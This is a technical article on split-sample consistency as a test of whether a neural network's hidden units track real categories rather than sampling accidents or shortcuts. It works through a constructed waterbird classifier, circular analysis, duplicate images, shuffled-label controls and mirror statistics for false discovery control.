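# Split-sample consistency as a test of whether a hidden unit tracks a real category

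## What the test checks, and what counts as an accidental correlation

Split-sample consistency tests whether an internal variable of a neural network tracks a real category. A network that learns to sort photographs, sentences or X-rays into categories computes many such variables, and researchers often interpret one as detecting something specific, such as webbed feet or negative sentiment. They usually base this interpretation on a correlation between the variable and a category in a set of labelled examples. When there are enough variables, a few will correlate with almost any category by chance. To guard against this, the analyst randomly divides the labelled examples into two halves, estimates on each half separately how strongly each variable counts towards each category, and keeps only the variables for which the two estimates agree.

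Such correlations easily arise by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent emotional responses in a dead salmon, includes a small demonstration. Its authors fed 300 sentences from film reviews to BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random, so it had learned nothing. They then correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the sentence was positive or negative, and some of the correlations were significant at the 5 per cent level. They deliberately did not correct for the number of comparisons, and they do not expect these correlations to survive such a correction.

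Researchers now test far more candidates. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for a single layer of a small language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features with a procedure designed to keep false finds to a tenth of those selected. It selected 129 as linked to the sentiment of film-review sentences. Enkhbayar interprets the other three quarters as noise or spurious correlation, but the procedure doesn't establish this, because it can also miss features with a weak but real link.

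### Hidden units and output weights

The simplest network to which the test applies has one hidden layer. An input $x$, say the pixels of a photograph, passes through a first set of weights and a simple nonlinear function, and the result is a list of numbers $h(x) = (h_1(x), \dots, h_m(x))$. Each number belongs to one hidden unit, and its value on a given example is the unit's activation on that example. The network then computes a score for every class,

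$$s(x) = W h(x) + b,$$

and predicts the class with the highest score. The matrix $W$ has one row per class and one column per hidden unit, and $b$ holds a fixed offset for each class. Column $j$ of $W$ contains the output weights of unit $j$, the numbers that multiply its activation in the class scores.

With two classes, only the difference $w_j$ between unit $j$'s two output weights matters, because adding the same amount to both changes no prediction. Under the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, the unit adds $w_j h_j(x)$ to the log-odds of the first class. For example, a unit with $w_j = 0.8$ and an activation of 2.5 adds 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The same arithmetic applies to the last layer of a much deeper network and to a simple classifier whose inputs are sparse autoencoder features, which is what Enkhbayar used.

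A single unit might stand for a category because this takes fewer connections than linking properties directly. Suppose a system has to guess a bird's unseen properties from the seen ones, and the properties are bill, feet, plumage, call and diet. Linking every pair takes ten connections, and the number grows roughly with the square of the number of properties. A central unit for "waterbird" needs only five, one to each property. Evidence passes from the observed properties through the central unit to the unobserved ones. However, this design cannot represent a dependence between two properties that holds only inside the category. Units in a trained network, unlike those in a hand-drawn diagram, have no labels, so an analyst has to infer what each one represents from activations and weights.

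Whether each hidden unit in a trained network tracks a single property seems to depend on the case. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained networks with 100 hidden units on artificial data in which one pattern of bits defined the label and a simpler pattern was only correlated with it. The hidden units separated into two groups, one with large incoming weights on the defining pattern and the other with large incoming weights on the simpler pattern. Sankaran (2021), in *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features*, used simulated tissue images whose true properties, such as the number and size of cells, were known in advance. Clusters of units correlated with several properties at once, and no unit corresponded neatly to one. Treating a unit as having a single nameable meaning is therefore a simplification, but it makes the test easier to understand.

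### Three reasons for a large output weight

The constructed example from here on is a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds. Its setting comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95 per cent of waterbirds in the training images appeared against water and 95 per cent of landbirds against land. A standard image network trained on these images reached 97.3 per cent accuracy on average, but only 60.0 per cent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

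The classifier in the example has 1,000 hidden units, five of which matter, and learned from images with the same skew. Its owner has held back 2,000 labelled images from the same source for the test and splits them into halves of 1,000, with 500 birds of each kind in each half.

| Unit | Responds to | Link to the label |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bill shape | Category relevance |
| B | Water in the background | Shortcut |
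| C | Nothing related to the label | Sampling accident |
| D and D′ | Webbed feet (near-duplicates of each other) | Category relevance, carried twice |

Unit C illustrates a *sampling accident*, a correlation that exists in the sample but not in the population it was drawn from. Suppose a quirk of lighting makes C strongly active on 6 per cent of all photographs, whatever the bird. A half with 500 birds of each kind would be expected to contain about 30 such photographs of each. If a particular half contains 40 of waterbirds and 20 of landbirds, a fit to that half will tend to give C a positive output weight. A gap at least that wide, in either direction, occurs for about one such unit in a hundred, so if 900 of the network's units are like C, about nine will show it.

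Unit B has a large output weight for a different reason. Water really does go with waterbirds in the whole population from which these images come, so the link is no fluke of the draw. It is a *shortcut*, a link that holds throughout the dataset's population without being part of what makes something a waterbird. One might hope that a network which had also learned bill shape would have no need of it. The loss function that Qiu and colleagues analyse shows why the weight stays. Let $\lambda$ be the share of examples in which shortcut and label agree, $\gamma_c$ the amount by which the category-relevant units push the score towards the right class, and $\gamma_s$ the push from the shortcut units. The average loss is

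$$L = -\lambda \log \varphi(\gamma_c + \gamma_s) - (1-\lambda)\log \varphi(\gamma_c - \gamma_s), \qquad \varphi(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$, the loss is lowest at $\gamma_s = \log 19$, about 2.9, if the category-relevant units contribute nothing. As $\gamma_c$ grows, the best value of $\gamma_s$ falls towards half that, about 1.5. A larger contribution from bills therefore makes the background less important to the fit, but still useful.

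*Category relevance* is the desired case. Unit A responds to something that belongs to waterbirds as such, and it stays linked to them when circumstances change. What belongs to a category is partly a human decision. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges this by placing the intended solution to a task "in the eye of the beholder". The paper also uses a scheme similar to the one here. Overfitting features work only on the training data, shortcut features also work on fresh data from the same distribution but fail under changed conditions, and intended features work in all three settings. One of its examples of a shortcut is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising the hospital, in some cases from a metal token visible on the scan, and combining this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

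Much of the literature uses "spurious correlation" for both accidents and shortcuts. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines the term to include both coincidental relationships and those confounded by an external variable. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers generally use the terms informally. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that very few machine-learning papers give a causal definition. Most called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed to generalise, differed from what a human would use, or did harm. This loose usage is usually harmless, but the distinction is central to this test because splitting the data at random removes coincidences and leaves confounding in place.

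### Why an accident seldom recurs

A chance correlation between lighting and waterbirds in one half of the images gives no reason to expect the same correlation in the other half. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2020) formalise this idea as two conditions in *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting*. The two estimates of a unit's weight must be independent, and for a null unit, at least one of them must be distributed symmetrically around zero. A null unit is one with no link to the label in the population, given the other units in the fit. Under these conditions, a null unit's two weights have an even chance of sharing a sign, while a relevant unit tends to get two large weights of the same sign. *A Scale-free Approach for False Discovery Rate Control in Generalized Linear Models* (2020) extends the reasoning to generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, the usual choice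 for a two-class refit. There, the conditions need to hold only approximately in large samples.

Agreement in sign is a weak filter by itself. If 900 of the 1,000 units are null, about 450 of them will pass it. Size does most of the work. Suppose each half yields a reliable z-score for every unit, that is, the estimated weight divided by its standard error, and the analyst counts a weight as large when the z-score lies beyond 2 in either direction. Around 41 of the 900 null units will clear that bar in one half. The chance that a given null unit clears it in both halves with the same sign is $2 \times 0.0228^2$, or about one in a thousand, so roughly one null unit in the whole network survives. (The supposition is generous. A half with 1,000 images cannot support ordinary z-scores for 1,000 units at once, and the fit needs either fewer units or a penalty on large weights.)

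A stricter threshold on all 2,000 images is a reasonable alternative when the z-scores are reliable. A cut-off of about 3.3 on the pooled z-score also lets through about one null unit in a thousand, and it makes fuller use of the data. With many correlated units and a penalised fit, however, the z-scores are often unreliable. The method of Dai and colleagues needs neither valid significance levels nor a model of how the units vary together. Symmetry around zero is enough, because the number of units whose two weights disagree in sign then indicates how many null units agree by chance.

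Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, looked for sparse autoencoder features that predict activity at single points of the human cortex. One feature was selected at 156 of 160 points across eight people. These were not eight independent replications, because all eight people had listened to the same 200 sentences, and a chance alignment between a feature and those sentences could recur in every person. Guarding against that requires splitting the data by sentence rather than by listener.

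The procedure itself is short.

1. Freeze the hidden units, and take labelled examples that played no part in training them.
2. Split the examples at random into two halves with the same proportion of each class.
3. Record every unit's activation on every example, and put the activations on a common scale.
4. Refit the output weights on each half separately, with identical settings.
5. Compare each unit's two output weights in sign and size.
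6. Keep the units that agree more closely than null units would.

The test appears to have no single founding paper. It combines the statistical practice of data splitting with newer work in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Dai and colleagues trace data splitting to 1970s work on judging predictions and choosing test statistics. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) combined selection methods with repeated subsampling. Sankaran, perhaps the closest predecessor, applied that technique to features learned by networks, using separate examples to learn the features and to select among them.

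### Four things "tracks a real category" can mean

Saying that a unit tracks a real category may mean only that its link to the label recurs in the other half of the data, which is what split-half agreement measures. A and B have such a link, but C does not. The webbed-feet signal shared by D and D′ also has one, although D and D′ may divide the weight between them differently in each half.

A slightly stronger claim is that the link also holds in new data from the same source, such as another thousand photographs from the same collection. The test supports this claim too if the images are independent draws, because each half is then new data for the other. It may not support the claim if the images are not independent. For example, if ten photographs of the same heron are spread across both halves, a unit that recognises only that heron can have a consistent output weight, but the link would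 not hold in another thousand photographs without that heron.

People most often care whether the link survives a change of environment, such as a move to a site where ducks stand on grass as often as they swim. B passes the split-sample test because both random halves contain the same skew, but it fails at the new site. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the same problem with images of stars and moons. In their training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. A simple network easily classified new images with this arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. The network had learned to classify by location, and testing it on more images with the original arrangement could not have distinguished that rule from one based on shape.

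Finally, the claim may be that the network uses the unit. This is separate from the other three claims, since a network can depend heavily on B and ignore a sound unit. The refit cannot settle it, because the refitted weights measure how useful a unit would be to a new classifier, and the original network may give the same unit a weight near zero. In the dead-salmon experiment, a simple classifier trained on the activations of an untrained BERT predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance, even though the network had never learned to use sentiment.

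Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested how often models rely on features that replicate across samples, using surface features of text rather than hidden units. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They searched for features linked to the answer in one part of the data, kept those whose link replicated in a separate part, and then edited each one out of the text to see whether a trained model's prediction changed. Of ten features that replicated, BERT relied on nine and a related model, RoBERTa, on six. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though its presence multiplied the odds of a contradiction by about ten.

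## Choosing the units and the data for the two halves

The first step requires labelled examples that were not used to train the hidden units. Holding these examples back leaves fewer for training. If the owner of the waterbird classifier has 7,000 labelled images in total, for example, each image reserved for the test is one the network cannot learn from. To avoid holding images back, an analyst can instead split the training images into two halves, or train a separate network on each half.

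| Design | Use of the 7,000 images | What agreement can show |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh-data refit | 5,000 train the network; the other 2,000 form two halves for refitting | The unit's link to the label holds beyond the images that shaped it |
| Training-data refit | All 7,000 train the network, then form two halves for refitting | Very little, because the unit already fits accidents in both halves |
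| Full retraining | Each half of 3,500 trains its own network | Training finds a similar unit again from different images |

A fresh-data refit tests the actual units the owner wants to interpret, but it loses power because each half has fewer examples. The z-score of a unit with a real link grows with the square root of the number of examples, so a unit that would average 4 on all 2,000 test images averages 2.83 on a half of 1,000. With the cut-off of 2 used earlier, this unit passes in both halves about 63 per cent of the time.

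Full retraining is a stricter test, since it also checks whether the network would have learned the unit from other images. But each network trains on only half the images and may miss a property it would have learned from the full set. The analyst also has to match the units in one network to those in the other. And the result concerns two new networks, not the one the owner already has.

### Why agreement on the training data proves little

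The flaw in the training-data refit is easiest to see when an analyst picks a unit by hand. Suppose the analyst computes a z-score for every unit on the full sample, notices a null unit that has reached 4 by chance, and only then splits the same sample into halves. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the unit's z-scores in the two halves. With halves of equal size, the full-sample score is $z = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and therefore

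$$z_1 = \frac{z}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{z_1 - z_2}{2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{z}{\sqrt{2}} - \frac{z_1 - z_2}{2}.$$

For a null unit, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Their difference is independent of their sum, so even when we pick the unit for its large sum, $(z_1 - z_2)/2$ still has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$. Given $z = 4$, each half's score has mean $4/\sqrt{2} = 2.83$ and standard deviation 0.71. The signs differ only if the difference term exceeds 2.83, or four standard deviations, in absolute value. This happens about six times in 100,000, so the signs agree more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

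The unit also clears the cut-off of 2 in both halves about 76 per cent of the time. An unselected null unit would do so about once in a thousand times. The relevant unit in the fresh-data refit above did so only 63 per cent of the time.

A stricter cut-off would not help. If a relevant unit has the same true effect in both halves, its difference term has exactly the same distribution as a null unit's. Once the analyst knows the full-sample z-score, seeing how it divides between two random halves adds no information about whether the unit is null. The chance that the signs disagree equals the ordinary two-sided p-value of the full-sample score, which selecting the unit had already made misleading. Among 32,768 null features, the size of the dictionary Enkhbayar used, about two should have z-scores above 4 or below -4 by chance.

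Training a unit on the labels has the same effect as using the labels to pick it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a unit's incoming weights in small steps that reduce the error on the training examples. Some of the reduction comes from real properties of waterbirds, and some from accidents in those particular images. An analyst picks from a fixed list of units, whereas training searches a continuous range of possible units for ones that fit the labels. The search uses both halves of the training data, so the resulting unit fits accidents in both.

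*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) describes an extreme case, in which networks of various widths were trained on CIFAR10, a standard collection of images in ten classes, with the labels replaced by random ones. Large enough networks reached zero training error, and their last-layer activations gathered around one point for each class, with the ten points as far apart as possible. Refitting the output weights on two halves of these images would mean fitting the same ten points twice, so every unit would get nearly the same weights both times. But the agreement would disappear on fresh images, because no unit can have a real link to random labels.

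Reusing training data also hurts when the labels are real. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, refitted a network's output weights on balanced data to reduce its dependence on shortcuts. They got significantly better results on several benchmarks with held-out examples than with reused training examples. They measured accuracy rather than split-half agreement, so this is only indirect support.

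### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists call the same mistake circular analysis, or double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues demonstrated it in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) with brain scans of people making one of two kinds of judgement about pictures of objects. They used all the scanning runs to select voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain, that responded differently between conditions. They then trained a classifier on only the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the type of object and the type of judgement with over 90 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50.

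They got equivalent results when they replaced the scans with random numbers. The split between odd and even runs was sound, but it came after the selection, which had already favoured voxels that happened to behave consistently in both sets of runs. When they selected voxels on independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the type of judgement also fell to chance, which showed that circular selection had produced the earlier result. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75 per cent but remained significant, so that effect was real but had been exaggerated.

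Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked the 134 functional brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and found at least one such analysis in 42 per cent of them. They did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on the distorted result. Their description of the error also applies to trained units, because they treat weighting measurements as a continuous form of selection.

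In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) measured how the harm from using the same data to select and evaluate depends on the strength of the signal. In one simulation, they chose the largest of several noisy measurements and computed an ordinary 90 per cent confidence interval for its true value. The interval contained the true value in less than 1 per cent of 2,000 simulated datasets when there was no real signal, and in 89 per cent when the signal was strong. Reusing the data therefore does little harm when a unit's link to the label is overwhelming, but such a unit doesn't need a split-sample test.

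### Testing after clustering

A related problem arises when the data also determine the categories. Biologists who measure gene activity in thousands of single cells often let an algorithm group the cells, then test which genes differ between the groups. The groups differ partly because the algorithm formed them from the same measurements used in the test. In a toy example from *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026), the common algorithm k-means has to form three groups from data that contain only two. It splits one real group in two, and a standard test almost always finds a difference between the two pieces.

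Splitting the cells does not automatically solve this. According to *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022), a test based on sample splitting remains "extremely anti-conservative", meaning it gives far too many false positives. Neufeld and colleagues explain that this happens because the only way to assign cells in one half to groups found in the other is to look at their gene activity, which is what the analyst wants to test.

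*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2020) develops one remedy, which keeps all the data together and changes the test. The new test compares the observed difference with the differences that would arise by chance, given that the algorithm had produced those groups. However, Neufeld and colleagues point out that each new selection procedure generally needs its own derivation. Deriving a test for neural network training looks far harder than deriving one for k-means, so fresh data is the more practical choice for neural networks.

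Wang, Lin and Zhao (2024), in *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting for Testing-after-Clustering*, cluster and test each half of the data separately. They then combine each gene's two results into a mirror statistic, a score that is positive when the halves agree in direction and negative when they disagree. Because "group 1" in one half may be "group 2" in the other, they first check whether the directions are reversed across the genes as a whole. In their simulations with the weakest signal, about 80 per cent of the genes that the naive method selected were false finds. Their own method also exceeded its target rate of false finds there with a single split, but stayed within it when they combined ten splits.

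They then tried several methods on real blood cells, within subtypes that experts considered uniform, where few or no genes should differ. Across 48 combinations of subtype and donor, the naive method found no differing genes in only 7. Repeated splitting found none in 23, or in 32 after a step that removes correlations between genes. Another method, which generates artificial single-group data for comparison, found none in 45, but it also missed many genes when two real cell types were present. Some of the genes found may really differ, because the subtypes may contain further cell states.

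Wang and colleagues' method resembles full retraining because each half produces its own groups, just as each half would train its own units. A fresh-data refit is less extensive but can suffice because people, rather than the network, supplied the labels. It would no longer suffice if the analyst labelled the test images by clustering the network's activations.

### Dividing the data into three parts

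A fresh-data refit needs one part of the data to learn the units and two more for the halves. Any decision that depends on the labels belongs in the learning part, including training the network and informally browsing for units that look interesting. Neufeld and colleagues note that this exploration can be completely unplanned, provided it doesn't use the data reserved for the test. If the analyst rotates the parts to make fuller use of the images, they have to retrain the network at each rotation. Kriegeskorte and colleagues give the corresponding rule for brain scans, where researchers must select the voxels again every time the test data change.

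Each half should contain the same proportion of every class, which is called stratified splitting. Stratifying hardly matters with 1,000 birds of each kind, because an unrestricted random half would usually contain within about 22 of the expected 500 of each kind. But if a class has only 20 of the 2,000 examples, about one unrestricted split in 25 would leave one half with five or fewer examples of that class.

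Stratifying gives each half ten examples of the rare class, but ten examples still give a noisy estimate of the class average. If activations vary equally in both classes, the standard error of the difference between class averages is about five times as large with 10 and 990 examples as with 500 and 500. This would reduce a unit's expected z-score from 4 to about 0.8. Disagreement between the halves about a rare class is therefore weak evidence against a unit. Discarding images of the common class until both classes have ten raises the standard error by another 40 per cent, so it's better to keep the unequal class sizes and make sure that each class has the same number of images in both halves.

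Stratifying also requires known classes. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, false discoveries slightly exceeded a strict target when one cell type was four times as common as the other. They suggest that very uneven splits were the cause. They could not prevent such splits by stratifying, because their method has to discover the cell types.

The scale of activations matters because large weights are penalised. If the analyst multiplies a unit's activations by ten, a weight one-tenth as large has the same effect on the class scores but adds only one-tenth as much to an L1 penalty. The penalty would then favour units with large activations, whatever their link to the label. To prevent this, analysts usually subtract each unit's mean activation and divide by its standard deviation. Computing both numbers once, on the learning part, ensures that a given weight has the same effect per unit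 of activation in both halves.

The analyst should also fix the strength of the penalty in advance. If it is tuned separately in each half, the two fits may shrink the weights by different amounts, and a unit may drop out of one half for that reason alone. Tuning on the training images tends to make the penalty too weak, because the units fit those images too well. Kirichenko and colleagues tuned theirs on half of their held-out data and then refitted on all of it, which suited their goal of better predictions. In a split-sample test, this would use one half for both tuning and fitting. Tuning on a separate set of a few hundred held-back images avoids the problem.

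### Duplicates and examples from one source

Several X-rays of one patient, or successive frames of a video, are no more independent than the ten photographs of one heron. *Methods of Selective Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (2025) gives the general rule that each cluster of related observations should stay together in one half. Kriegeskorte and colleagues do this with entire scanning runs. The rule also applies to the training data, because a test image with a near-copy among the training images isn't really new.

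To see how copies create false agreement, suppose that a share $r$ of the images in each half have a copy in the other half, with the same label and nearly the same activations. The copies contribute the same accident to both fits. A null unit's two z-scores then have a correlation of $r$ instead of zero, and their signs agree with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

The table applies this to the 900 null units of the waterbird classifier, again with a cut-off of 2.

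| Images with a copy in the other half | Null units whose signs agree | Null units that pass, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 56% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 67% | 7.3 |
| All | 100% | 41 |

Keeping copies in the same half restores the even chance of matching signs, but it does not correct the z-scores. If every image has one copy in its own half and the analyst counts both separately, the standard errors are too small by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. About 11 of the 900 null units then pass instead of one. The analyst should keep only one image from each set of copies, or use standard errors that account for the grouping.

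Treating related observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, examined one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found it in 12 per cent of the papers. Lazic suspected it in another 36 per cent but could not confirm it. The same obstacle affects this test, because a dataset that does not record which animal, patient or website each example came from cannot be split correctly.

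### The shuffled-label control

A simple control is to shuffle the labels randomly among the examples, rerun the whole test, and count the units that pass. Every unit is null when the labels are shuffled, so about one of the 1,000 units in the waterbird classifier should pass. If an average of 12 pass over a hundred shuffles, something is wrong with the test. The problems this control can detect depend on the design and on when the labels are shuffled.

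In a fresh-data refit, the analyst shuffles the labels of the 2,000 test images before splitting them, without changing the network. If too many units still pass, the z-scores may be unreliable, for instance because the fit has too many units for the number of images. This check will also catch a programming mistake that puts the same images into both halves, since each of those images has the same shuffled label in both.

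Copies stored as separate images are harder to detect. If the analyst shuffles labels image by image, two copies of one photograph usually receive unrelated labels, so the control misses the false agreement that the copies cause when the real labels are used. Giving all photographs of one heron the same shuffled label preserves the effect, but the analyst has to know which photographs show the same heron. The control also cannot reveal a shortcut. Shuffling breaks every link to the label, including the one between water and waterbirds, so unit B fails the test with shuffled labels and still passes it with the real ones.

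When the output weights are refit on the training data, shuffling the labels only before the refit gives false reassurance. The units fit accidents in the original labels that are unrelated to the shuffled labels, so agreement between the halves falls to chance even though the original test was circular. To expose the effect of reusing the training data, the analyst has to shuffle the labels first, train a new network on them, and refit its output weights on halves of the same data. If the network is large enough to memorise random labels, many units should then agree across the halves.

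With full retraining, the analyst must also shuffle the labels before training. Each network can memorise the random labels in its own half, but the two networks should agree only at chance level. Agreement above chance may mean that the analyst used the output weights to match units between the networks, or that both networks started from the same output weights and training did not fully erase them.

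Another control randomises the network instead of the labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, and reports that this comparison removes some false discoveries made by classifiers trained on activations. A unit in a random network can still pass a split-sample test legitimately, because even a random function of a photograph may respond more strongly to blue images, and blue images more often contain waterbirds. If units pass with random weights but not with shuffled labels, their link to the label is real in that population but is not evidence that training produced the link.

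## Measuring whether a unit's output weights agree

The two refits give every hidden unit two versions of its output weights. The analyst can judge whether they agree by comparing only their signs, requiring both to be large, or combining sign and size into one score. Before comparing the weights, the analyst needs to put them on a common scale and, with more than two classes, give them a common zero point.

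### A common scale and zero point

Standardising the activations keeps a penalty from favouring some units over others and also makes the sizes of the units' weights comparable. Without it, units whose activations vary little would pass a threshold on raw weights more easily. Dai and colleagues standardise every feature for this reason. In a fit without a penalty, dividing each weight by its standard error also removes the effect of scale.

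Standardised weights can still differ in how noisy they are, because a unit's weight is harder to estimate when the other units largely predict its activation. *A Scale-free Approach for False Discovery Rate Control in Generalized Linear Models* corrects for this by multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of the part of the activation that the other units do not predict. If they predict 91 per cent of the variance, this standard deviation is 0.3, and the weight is about 3.3 times as noisy as that of a unit that the others do not predict at all. Without the correction, such noisy weights would be overrepresented at the top of any ranking by size.

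The zero point matters because of how networks usually turn class scores into probabilities. The softmax function gives class $k$ the probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}.$$

As with two classes, adding the same number to a unit's weight for every class leaves these probabilities unchanged. Two sets of weights can therefore look different and define the same classifier. Suppose the bird classifier had three classes, waterbirds, landbirds and birds of prey, and the two halves gave one unit these weights:

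| | Raw weights | Centred | Relative to birds of prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1.2, 0.4, −0.1 | 0.7, −0.1, −0.6 | 1.3, 0.5, 0 |
| Second half | 0.2, −0.6, −1.1 | 0.7, −0.1, −0.6 | 1.3, 0.5, 0 |

The raw weight for landbirds changes sign, although the halves agree perfectly. Centring subtracts the unit's average weight over the classes. An analyst can instead subtract its weight for one reference class, which makes each remaining weight a change in log-odds against that class. A rare class is a poor reference because its noisy weight enters every comparison. With centring, a unit that raises the score of only one class out of ten by 3 has a weight of 2.7 for that class and −0.3 for each of the others. The nine small negative weights will tend to agree across the halves, but this agreement is not evidence about any of those nine classes individually.

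A penalty on squared weights centres the weights automatically, because centred weights have the smallest sum of squares. Without a penalty, gradient descent never changes a unit's average weight over the classes. If both refits start from the same random weights, they therefore keep the same average, which makes their raw weights agree more than they should.

### Correlation over the classes

With many classes, the natural measure is the correlation between a unit's two lists of weights. Pearson correlation subtracts each list's mean and so ignores the arbitrary offset, while cosine similarity requires centring the lists first. A high correlation is stronger evidence of agreement when there are more classes. With two classes, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, so it measures only whether the signs agree. With three classes of equal size, about 14 per cent of null units would have a correlation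 above 0.9 by chance, compared with about two in 10,000 with ten classes.

The correlation between halves also understates how reliable the weights from the full dataset are, because each half is noisier. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a correction for this in 1910, originally for psychological tests. Let $T$ be the variance of the true weights over the classes and $E$ the variance of the noise in one half. The correlation between halves is then $r = T/(T+E)$. Using all the data halves the noise variance, which gives

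$$\frac{T}{T + E/2} = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

Correcting for the halved sample size raises a correlation of 0.6 between halves to 0.75, the value expected between two independent samples of the full size. The correction does not help decide whether a unit is null, because it raises a chance correlation of 0.9 to 0.95. It also assumes that the noise in the two halves is independent. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) illustrates how shared noise can inflate a correlation. The paper examines whether a language model's uncertainty about a question is associated with how much its accuracy changes when irrelevant text precedes the question. Estimating both quantities from the same trials gave a strong association, but estimating them from separate trials gave a rank correlation of only 0.21.

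A single correlation across all the units of a network can hide the few that matter. If five units out of 1,000 have expected z-scores of 3 or −3, with the same sign in both halves, and the rest have expected z-scores of 0, the correlation is only about 0.04.

Any correlation over classes also does not measure how large the weights are. Two lists of tiny weights can correlate perfectly, so the analyst needs a second criterion for size.

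### Sign and size in the bird example

In the original two-class problem, each unit has one weight per half, so the trade-off between sign and size is easy to calculate. Suppose the classifier has 1,000 null units and each half yields reliable z-scores. Unit A, which responds to bill shape, has an expected z-score of 3 in each half, or 4.24 on all 2,000 images.

| Rule | Null units that pass, out of 1,000 | Chance that unit A passes |
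|---|---|---|
| Same sign in both halves | 500 | 99.7% |
| Beyond 2.5 in one given half | 12 | 69% |
| Same sign, beyond 2.5 in both halves | 0.08 | 48% |
| Same sign, sizes adding to more than 5.59 | 0.08 | 61% |
| Pooled z-score beyond 3.95 | 0.08 | 61% |

As before, the size requirement removes most of the null units. But unit A must also meet it in both halves, with a 69 per cent chance in each, so it passes only 48 per cent of the time. A pooled test with the same expected number of false passes detects unit A 61 per cent of the time.

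Requiring both of a unit's z-scores to exceed 2.5 is the same as requiring the smaller one to exceed 2.5. Ranking units by their smaller z-score therefore shows which units would pass at any threshold.

Adding the sizes of the two halves' z-scores recovers the lost power in this example. When the signs agree, the sum is $\sqrt{2}$ times the size of the pooled z-score, so a test on the sum selects almost the same units as a test on the pooled score. The drop from 61 to 48 per cent therefore comes entirely from requiring each half to pass the threshold separately.

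In a real refit, splitting loses more power because two small fits are less precise than one large fit. In least-squares regression with normally distributed activations, the variance of a weight is proportional to $1/(n-p-1)$, where $n$ is the number of images and $p$ the number of units. With 500 units in the fit, a half of 1,000 images carries a third of the information in all 2,000. If unit A still had a z-score of 4.24 on the full data, its expected score in each half would be 2.45. It would clear 2.5 in both halves 23 per cent of the time, and the sum rule would detect it 31 per cent of the time. With 100 units, each half carries 47 per cent of the information, and the extra loss nearly disappears. The owner can shortlist units using the images that trained the network, since this leaves the test images unused.

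One thing the analyst gets in return is protection against a result that depends on a few unusual images. A unit with z-scores of 6 and 0.2 passes the pooled test with 4.4, but fails any rule that requires a clear effect in both halves. (The sum rule does not give this protection.)

Splitting the sample also provides evidence about the number of false passes. The pooled test depends on accurate standard errors. If they are too small by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, about 5.2 null units per thousand pass it instead of 0.08. A fixed threshold of 2.5 in both halves is not much safer, since three per thousand pass with the same error. But about as many null units will have large weights with opposite signs in the two halves, and the analyst can count those to estimate the number of false passes.

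### The mirror statistic

Dai and colleagues turn this count into a procedure. They give unit $j$ a mirror statistic, the kind of score that Wang and colleagues used for genes:

$$M_j = \operatorname{sign}(b_{j1} b_{j2})\, f(|b_{j1}|, |b_{j2}|),$$

where $b_{j1}$ and $b_{j2}$ are its weights in the two halves and $f$ increases with the size of both. They consider three forms of $f$, which treat uneven pairs differently:

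| Weights in the two halves | Twice the smaller size | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 and 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 and −2 | −4 | −6 | −5 |

They prove that the sum has the highest power in a simplified setting where all relevant units are equally strong and the estimates are only weakly correlated. The sum also did best in their simulations of linear regression. Its advantage may be small elsewhere, since *A Scale-free Approach for False Discovery Rate Control in Generalized Linear Models* reports little difference between the three in most cases and uses the product. With more than two classes, the analyst could multiply the two centred weights for each class and add up the products. If a null unit's list of weights is equally likely to occur with all signs reversed, this total is also symmetric around zero.

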